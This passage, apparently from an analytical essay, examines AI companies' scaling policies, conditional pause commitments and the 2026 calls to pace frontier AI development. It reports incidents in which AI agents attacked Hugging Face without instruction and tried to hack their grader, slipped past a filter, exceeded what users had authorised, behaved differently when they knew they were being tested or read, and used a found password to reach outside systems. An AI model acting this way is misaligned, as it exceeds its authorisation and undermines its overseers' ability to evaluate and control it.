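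He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This is a weak reason, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. His point makes more sense if he means that those companies would refuse even a pause that everyone joined, which game theorists call deadlock. That reading fits his statement that he doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem. Anthropic's official text, published the same day, cites "a collective action problem", so the company and its policy's main author seem to disagree about what kind of problem the race is.

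Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Anthropic's delay of its next training run in November 2026 may contradict this prediction, depending on whether a delay of more than a month is significant and how much the policy contributed to it.

### Zvi Mowshowitz's charge of broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts much of this. He doesn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he thanks it for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word just before a release. But he objects that people relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes it harder to trust the next promise from Anthropic or another lab.

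He also examines the escape clause in version 2 of the policy, where Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to reach the threshold. The old clause did not cover that case, so Karnofsky's point that escape clauses had always existed only partly answers the charge.

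It is harder to tell how many people relied on the promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He admitted that the policy had been easy to misread and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

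Others had never believed in the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in it. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong then reasonably asked where he had said so beforehand.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks both sides are right. In a remark that thezvi quotes, he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for having made the promise. That seems fair. The old text would have misled rivals trying to predict Anthropic if the company was never going to pause alone, and the new text is at least more accurate. But rivals have also learned that Anthropic can rewrite a promise whenever its board agrees, and they will presumably read the next one with that in mind.

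### Clauses that depend on a competitor

Other companies have also made promises that change depending on what a competitor does. The table gives the exact condition for each. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Document | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do" | OpenAI stops competing with the project and helps it |
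| Anthropic's policy, version 2, 2024 | A rival "passes or is about to pass a Capability Threshold without implementing equivalent Required Safeguards", seriously endangering the world | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, if it leads | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Anthropic delays until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead |
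| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, if rivals are careful | "strong evidence that all competitors" with comparable models can make a strong safety case | Anthropic delays until it is at least as safe as they are |

OpenAI's charter is unusual because it contains a clause that would take the company out of the race. The charter says a typical trigger would be a rival with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Some rivals have claimed something close to that. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. But OpenAI would have to agree that the rival was ahead, was close to AGI and shared OpenAI's values. By the time it believed all three, it would probably have lost the race already. The conditions could be met in principle, but OpenAI has a strong incentive not to recognize that they have been.

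The 2024 and 2025 clauses are far easier to satisfy. If just one other developer released a dangerous model without safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI could both have weakened theirs, even if that developer had never signed anything. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind also warned in 2025 that its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

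The two clauses in version 3.0 apply only to a "highly capable" model. Anthropic's working test for its threshold on automated research is whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic had such a model and were well ahead of everyone, it would have to delay. But if US companies stay within a few months of each other, it is hard to imagine "clear evidence" that nobody else would catch up soon. Even with such evidence, the delay could last only as long as the lead.

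Anthropic would also have to delay if all its competitors could show they had contained the danger and Anthropic could not. This clause could apply, but not if even one competitor kept its safety work secret. Neither clause applies if rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic describes as likely. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

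Removing every escape clause would not necessarily help. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against work on a Pentagon drone programme, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. The pledge had no exception for competition, but Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Google could drop the pledge because nobody outside the company could hold it to its promise.

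### Offers to stop if everyone else does

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They wanted its CEO, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Guido Reichstadter, on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanded an immediate end to the AI race.

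The London request was clever because agreeing to it would have required nothing of Google unless its rivals also agreed. Google's agreement could also have given those rivals a statement to match. Hassabis did not make the statement during the strike, and Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and every country joined, and he said he thought he would. If he meant it, he prefers joint restraint to a race, which rules out deadlock on his side. His answer doesn't quite show that he is in a stag hunt, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to stop, but would then be tempted to restart in secret.

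The hunger strikers had asked about the major companies, perhaps half a dozen organisations whose leaders know one another. The question at Davos broadened the condition to every company and every country, so a single holdout anywhere would free Google to continue. Joliot had set a similar condition for secrecy in 1939 but went on to publish. Hassabis was answering an interviewer's hypothetical question, and he did not say which companies counted, how long they would have to stop or how he would know that they had. Google did not turn his answer into a policy.

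Anthropic took up conditional restraint again in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that help to develop their successors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already had an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and the contents list of the 8 July version still includes it. As first written in February, the appendix sets a condition that is easier to meet than the one in the question Hassabis answered at Davos, because it covers only competitors that have highly capable models or are about to have them, not the rest of the world. But it requires those competitors to be demonstrably safe, and proving that is harder than proving that they have stopped.

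## The calls to slow AI development in 2026

In its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It also wanted labs to be able to show credibly that they had slowed, but gave few details beyond a comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the essay was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

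Five months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. In the meantime, employees of rival companies had made a joint appeal, Amodei had made his own, and several competitors had said they agreed with him.

### The employees' letter of July

*Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI down because society might need "the option to buy time". A person could sign it without thinking that the time to slow down had come, or ever would.

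By 29 July, 1,171 people had signed. Of the first twenty people listed, eight were from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI or its foundation, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines. None of the twenty worked for Musk's xAI, and Amodei was the only one who ran a frontier developer.

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer. People in those jobs have a large say in what their companies train, so their signatures probably mattered more to rivals than the total number did. But they signed as individuals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted somebody to build tools for slowing down, but rivals could not infer that OpenAI would use them.

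In his remark about common knowledge, John Schulman also said he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Before July, a chief executive considering such a proposal could not be sure how rival companies would receive it. The letter showed that the general idea had senior supporters at OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Amodei knew this when he published his own appeal two months later.

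### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

The second was a July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Amodei stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, that they sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the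 same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei wrote that incidents milder than the attack had happened at Anthropic too, and asked every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own. Because he did this instead of using the attack to criticise a rival, Sam Altman probably found it easier to agree with him in public.

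Amodei's plan had three steps, though he did not insist on their order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though competition law would make some of this hard without government help. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

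Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Amodei asked for a slower pace and offered inspection, but he wrote that pacing did not mean "halting model training or technical progress". He did not commit Anthropic to train or release anything later than planned, whereas Berg and his co-signatories had put off their own experiments when they asked others to do the same.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other to a slower pace only if they detect cheating soon enough. Inspection by evaluators inside each company could still speed up detection, provided the evaluators are allowed to tell rival firms what they find.

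### What the other chief executives endorsed

Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, but credits only Altman with a promise to let evaluators in.

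The claim that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours is true only in a weak sense. Altman accepted the first step and the general aim, but did not say which training run OpenAI would postpone or what limit it would accept if Anthropic accepted the same one. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to anything. Hassabis had already said in January that he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined, so his support in September gave rivals little new information.

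Altman's promise about evaluators was worth more than his agreement. A company that meant to race could easily praise pacing but would be more reluctant to let outsiders read its internal data and interview its staff. The promise was also specific enough for people to notice if OpenAI broke it.

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example supports the view that a company can hold back a faulty model without an agreement. It does not address Amodei's other worry, that companies would automate their research too quickly because their rivals were doing so.

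Three of the twenty signatories listed at the top of the July letter were Meta employees, including the company's chief scientist. Within two months, Meta's actions showed that their signatures did not indicate what the company would do.

President Trump also refused. Alberto quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. These refusals damaged the plan more than Zuckerberg's did, because Amodei had said that his second step would partly need government support and that his third was a matter for governments.

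### The eleven weeks after the call

The table lists what companies released and what they held back between Amodei's two essays, with the most likely reason for each. The September entries come mainly from reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. The count of Google's autumn releases comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan and a weaker source.

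| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | OpenAI promises to admit embedded evaluators | The call |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 | Competition |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Incidents involving its agents |
| 28 September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
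| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Mixed |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first | Competition |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google rolls out four Gemini 4 models | Competition |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus discloses a delay of more than a month in training a new base model | Fear of theft, perhaps also the call |
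| November | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release new flagship models within ten days | Competition |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models for capabilities research, and a hold on new frontier releases | The call, and concern about misuse |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence | Its own pause, and perhaps the call |

OpenAI gave up the most in September by pausing, but Amodei deserves little credit for it. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent in a training run that slipped past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to its own agents. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack and before Amodei's essay,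 so it would probably have paused again without him.

The same goes for GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. A company has commercial reasons not to sell such a model, whatever it thinks about pacing.

Incidents had also led Anthropic to hold back some work. Its prospectus describes four models that reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model used a stored password it found to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of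 its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

The November releases are weaker evidence that the call failed than they seem. Training a frontier model can take months, and testing follows. Companies had probably done much of the work on those models before 12 September, so a company that slowed its research that day might still have released a model in November. The better test is whether the next generation arrives later than it otherwise would have, but outsiders will find this hard to judge because companies rarely publish their schedules.

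### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump, who had rejected new guardrails for AI about two weeks earlier. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Amodei likens the accord to his proposal for embedded evaluators, writing that it "advocated similar steps across the industry." The comparison is generous, because an auditor may visit once a year and examine what the company chooses to prepare, whereas an embedded evaluator is supposed to be there when something goes wrong. None of the measures listed in the news reports would slow training, which may be why Zuckerberg's company could sign.

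The call's contribution to the accord is hard to judge. Amodei and Altman had both asked for outside scrutiny, and the accord followed within seventeen days. But the hacking incidents had already alarmed many people, and OpenAI had called for binding national rules three days before Amodei's essay. The accord probably shows how far Trump was willing to go on safety without accepting a slower pace.

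### How much the evaluators could see

The promises of access for evaluators are the best evidence that the call changed what a rival promised. Anthropic offered access, Altman matched the offer the same day, and Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators. thezvi calls both promises excellent but doubts that the evaluators are getting all the access promised. He attributes any shortfall to trade secrets and the expense and nuisance of letting in outsiders, and does not accuse the companies of bad faith.

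Even limited access produced information that rivals could not easily have got otherwise. A few weeks before the second essay, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from the help of AI itself, the Associated Press reports. This assessment, from people who do not work for Amodei, supports his first reason for slowing down.

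The estimate is also awkward for Anthropic, which called for pacing but had been speeding up. The comparison with the previous year mostly covers months before September, so it does not show that Anthropic ignored its own call. If METR repeated the measurement every quarter at both OpenAI and Anthropic, each company could see whether the other was slowing down. That would do more to sustain joint restraint than another round of endorsements.

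### The second essay and the 14-day rule

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he turned from his rivals to Congress. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that thezvi quotes with approval. Amodei proposed that a law should require:

- assessments of the risks of commercial models
- testing by government agencies or organisations they license
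- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a block on training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lotz (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the CEO wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas.

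thezvi supports most of the list but doubts that the first two items would have much force. A company that did not care about safety could write a risk assessment that met the letter of the law, and he says Anthropic itself has already written one framework for a California law and another that it actually uses.

The speed limit, the most novel item, would require a company to wait after training a new model before using it to build the next one, so that people have time to study it. Amodei compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Freedom Bunker reports that he wants Congress to set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

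If a company trains a model that advances the frontier every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capabilities research for 12 per cent of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days keeps it out for 50 to 75 per cent. These figures overstate the slowdown, because the company can use the previous model in the meantime and loses only the new model's advantage over it. If each model is just slightly better than the last, a 14-day wait slows research very little.

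This means Anthropic gives up little by following the rule, which makes the rule a weak signal but also easy for a rival to copy. A company that wanted to test whether others would follow could reasonably start with a small step. But Anthropic had only just announced the rule when the second essay came out, so rivals had not had time to respond.

Anthropic is holding back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. The hold came soon after the company released a model that reached the top of Artificial Analysis's index. Delaying the next release does less harm to a company's business when customers already think its model is the best. The hold may do Anthropic more harm if a competitor overtakes it during that time.

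### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

Also on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it became far more intelligent than people. They therefore wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

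OpenAI's proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much their monitoring of models must improve before each threshold. OpenAI suggests starting with whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, because this has become harder as models have improved.

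The proposed thresholds use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score 1.

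Developers could not tell exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. A numerical threshold would solve that problem. If the companies agreed to stop at a perplexity of 4 on a particular collection of text, for example, each would know when it had to show its safeguards, and an evaluator could check.

The measure also has weaknesses. Scores depend on the text used for testing, so companies would have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving how well it predicts ordinary text, so a company could stay within the threshold while its models became considerably more dangerous. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

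NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided by itself to publish its progress on perplexity over time, although this is commercially sensitive. If OpenAI reports the figures honestly, rivals can see whether its models are still improving quickly at prediction. But OpenAI did not announce a new pause, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

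He and Brockman also described the problem of assurance as a developer experiences it. OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and it said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". A developer in a stag hunt would have the same complaint. But they presented the pause as an example of restraint when it was a response to incidents, and a rival should not take it as evidence that OpenAI would stop when nothing had gone wrong.

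The two proposals came out on the same day, which may have made it harder to settle on either. Amodei's speed limit sets how long a company must wait after training a model, while OpenAI's thresholds set what it must prove before training a better one. A developer could adopt either and still look uncooperative to supporters of the other. The last item in Amodei's list overlaps with OpenAI's proposal, since both would block progress past a threshold until safeguards caught up. That is the most obvious basis for an agreement, although neither company has said where the first threshold should be.

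### Checking the delay against Anthropic's prospectus

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the central passage of the second essay. In it, Amodei says Anthropic "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and so delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it has not made satisfactory progress by January.

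The company had told investors something similar five weeks earlier. On 26 October it filed the public version of its S-1, the document American companies must publish before they sell shares to the public, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). In the section on risks, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) also reports the delay.

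These are probably the same delay. Both accounts concern a new base model and the security of its weights, and six weeks is more than a month. The timing leaves some doubt, because in October Anthropic described a delay that had apparently already happened, but Amodei describes one running from November to January. The filing could refer to a decision to postpone the November start, or to an earlier delay that Anthropic later extended.

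If it is the same delay, Anthropic decided on it within 44 days of Amodei's first essay, before it could know whether any rival would slow down. That is better evidence of sincerity than a delay announced in reply to someone else's. But the prospectus gives protection against theft as the reason, and any company wants to stop competitors from stealing its main product. Amodei cites both alignment and security. The more of the delay that was due to security, the less evidence it gives rivals that Anthropic is willing to give something up for everyone's safety.

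Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the second essay. The rise does not show that the delay did the company little harm, because investors could already have read about a delay in the prospectus, and other news may have moved the price.

### Whether rivals should believe Amodei

Amodei's first essay appeared in September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The company had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, and its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. Alberto mentions the possible reading that the first essay was a marketing ploy for the listing, but chooses to take Amodei at his word.

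Some of what Anthropic did is hard to explain as marketing. For example, it warned investors that safety could cost the company money, which could make its shares less attractive. But such warnings also protect a company from lawsuits, so they do not prove that Anthropic expects to pause often.

The prospectus creates a different problem for Amodei. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from it that Anthropic will admit evaluators even if no other company does, but will take its other pacing measures only if the whole industry joins in. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop of recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei wrote a month later that full recursive self-improvement would be dangerous for any company. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic means to keep people involved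 in a largely automated process, but a rival might understandably prepare for the version that Anthropic gave its investors.

The company also reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, about thirteen times its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. Those payments will fall due over many years and its revenue is growing fast, so it can afford a six-week delay. Amodei said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but a delay that long would be much harder to finance unless customers kept paying for the existing models.

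Yet Anthropic postponed a training run to improve security, without waiting for its rivals. Either thezvi's reading of the prospectus is slightly too strong, or the company does not count such a delay as pacing.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Amodei answered that the California safety law Anthropic had supported didn't threaten start-ups, because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

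Critics repeated the argument after the second essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that developers rich enough to employ armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules meant for them and shutting others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

The charge fits some of Amodei's five principles better than others. Tech Trenches objects that a smaller lab would struggle with the cost, which applies to risk assessments, licensed testing and resident evaluators. An exemption for small companies helps a start-up only until it becomes a serious competitor, which is when the leading labs would most like to stop it.

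A speed limit on self-improvement, such as a 90-day ban on using each new model for research, would hurt Anthropic at least as much as most of its rivals, because Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Anthropic's own rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress used the same wording and meant the frontier of the whole industry, a company in second place could use its new models for research immediately while the leader waited. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to design such a law, though it might hope to change the wording later.

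Amodei's self-interest also does not make his claims false. METR's estimate and the reports on the Hugging Face attack would support his concern even if he had written both essays to please investors. Kuang and colleagues found that fewer players followed advice from someone who stood to gain from it, and rivals may likewise discount Amodei's warnings. But they can check much of the evidence against what happens in their own laboratories.

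### What outsiders can check

They cannot check the delay in the same way. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the reader Archimedes asks whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining a generation of models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable given the November releases, since a company that has recently launched a flagship model may have no reason to start pretraining the next one immediately.

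Other readers defended Anthropic. Jacob Young thought an employee would expose the company if it secretly raced ahead after making such a public statement. Afterimage argued that faking a pause now would lose trust for a very small gain, although he thought the temptation might grow if superintelligence were only months away. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was giving up more than time, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

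The argument about whistleblowers works well against an outright lie. Many people inside Anthropic must know when it planned to start pretraining, and hundreds of employees across the industry have already signed their names to concerns about the pace of AI development. The argument is weaker against a delay that is real but convenient, because whistleblowers would have nothing to expose if Anthropic had postponed a run that its engineers were not quite ready to begin.

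An embedded evaluator from METR with employee-like access could look at the training schedule from before the decision, check whether the chips and data were ready in November, and report whether the delay changed the plan. Anthropic would not have to publish anything about the model's design. If the company is still holding back in February with its chips and data ready, the delay will also be much harder to explain as an ordinary gap between training runs.

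## Stopping first or stopping only if others do

In November 2026, Anthropic put off its next training run without waiting for a rival to do the same. That autumn, several writers who all take seriously the idea that AI could kill everyone argued about whether a careful company should go much further and stop alone.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started the argument with *Against SURA* (2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for a view he opposes. By his account, its supporters think that a company worried about AI must stop even if its rivals don't, that worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on. He complains that they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

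### Saving the lead for later

Alexander groups the alternatives into Plan A and Plan C. Plan A is to work for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. Plan C applies if that fails. The companies he calls "alignment-pilled", which are convinced that AI may not do what its makers intend, would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would spend that time on alignment research and release their system just before a careless rival could release its own.

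The timing matters because a company can use up its lead only once. Suppose two careful companies are both six months ahead of their closest rival. If they stop today and nobody follows, they have six months to study today's models before the rival catches up. If they stop just before superintelligence, they get the same six months, but with far more advanced models to study and to help with the research.

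Alexander admits that this is dangerous and that the companies would have to get many subtle points right, such as recognising the brink when they reached it. But he cannot think of a better plan for a world that fails to agree on a pause, and he objects to people who would give up the chance to carry it out for a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A.

Alexander also thinks opinion has swung too far. Until about 2023, most people who worked on AI safety expected to need Plan C. ChatGPT then drew the public's attention to AI, which made a global pause look more achievable, and he agrees that safety workers were right to put more effort into pursuing one. But he worries that newcomers now mistake Plan C for a plot to speed up AI.

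### Geoffrey Irving's limited pause

Three days later Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, replied that hardly anyone should defend the version of stopping that Alexander attacked. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version.

1. A frontier developer announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs. It may also stop smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable.
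2. It defines the pause in its own terms, following the way its teams and work are already organised. It says it would like to adapt and strengthen the definition with other companies and countries, so that their pauses gradually become compatible.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment research and to products instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it starts training again.

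The last step answers much of Alexander's complaint, because the company has a plan for what happens if the race continues. The earlier payoff table for two developers can show how much difference this makes, if its numbers are treated as what each gets per quarter. If both race for ten quarters, each gets 40. Suppose A stops for the first quarter and gets nothing, then gets 8 a quarter from a joint pause if B joins, or goes back to racing for 4 a quarter if B doesn't. If *q* is the chance that B joins after the first quarter, A can expect 36 + 36*q*, which is more than 40 if *q* is above 11 per cent. If A instead stops for all ten quarters whatever B does, it can expect 72*q*, so *q* has to be above 56 per cent for A to do better than by racing.

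A failed pause may also leave lasting damage. If A has lost customers and researchers and gets only 3 a quarter after it restarts, it needs *q* to be above 29 per cent. That is still far below the level an open-ended stop requires.

The deadline also gives B a reason to stop that an unconditional pause does not. In a prisoner's dilemma where B gets 10 by racing while A holds back, B has no reason to join a pause that A will continue anyway. But if A will restart after one quarter, B can expect 4 in each of the remaining nine quarters if it stays out and 8 in each if it joins. B might still join and then cheat in secret.

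All of this depends on other developers responding to a pause. Karnofsky doubted that a pause by Anthropic would alarm anyone. The June 2026 LessWrong post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues the opposite, that Anthropic's "we can't pause alone" ignores many of the effects a lone pause could have. Nobody has tested this properly. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 came closest, but OpenAI was responding to incidents and did not invite others to join.

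### Why a conditional promise may be harder to keep

Irving denies that a company would more readily promise to stop if others do than actually stop. A conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026, when it stopped training its most capable models to make repairs, illustrates his point. Suppose Google had promised in August to pause if OpenAI did. Google would then have had to decide whether a pause for repairs met the condition, how long OpenAI meant it to last and whether OpenAI was keeping to it. Google's lawyers could have argued that the condition was met or that it wasn't, and its commercial staff would have preferred to keep training.

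Tests of the models do not settle such questions either. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, treats evaluating risk and restraining development as separate abilities. A company with a conditional promise needs both, and it also has to assess its rivals.

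Irving's own version still has part of this problem, because the company must decide at the end of its pause whether others have followed. But if the evidence is unclear, a company that has set an end date will resume training because it lacks good reason to extend the pause, whereas under a conditional promise the pause would never start.

Conditional promises can also be sincere and achieve nothing. If Anthropic says it will stop when OpenAI stops, and OpenAI says the same about Anthropic, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. They could avoid this by making the condition a public act. Each company might promise to stop for 30 days from 1 March if every company on a list has published the same promise by 1 February. No company would then have to guess whether a rival had already slowed down before deciding whether to stop.

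### Four questions for any pause

The table compares Irving's proposal with the open-ended stop that Alexander opposes and with a conditional promise.

| | Open-ended lone stop | Irving's limited pause | Conditional promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the first cost?** | The company that stops, with no limit | The company that stops, until it restarts | Nobody until the condition is met, then everyone |
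| **What counts as joining?** | It makes no difference | Rivals pausing too, on terms that the companies can bring closer together later | Whatever the promise specifies |
| **Who judges?** | Nobody has to | At first, the company that paused | Each company, unless they name an outsider |
| **When does it lapse?** | When the company changes its mind | When others have had time to follow and have not | When a named company starts again |

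The first drawback of stopping alone is losing ground to rivals, which makes every developer reluctant to do it. Moving researchers to product work, as Irving suggests, would reduce the loss, since the company could keep improving what it sells. But it would also make the pause less convincing, because a rival that sees a "paused" company launch a better coding tool every month may reasonably doubt that the company is giving up much.

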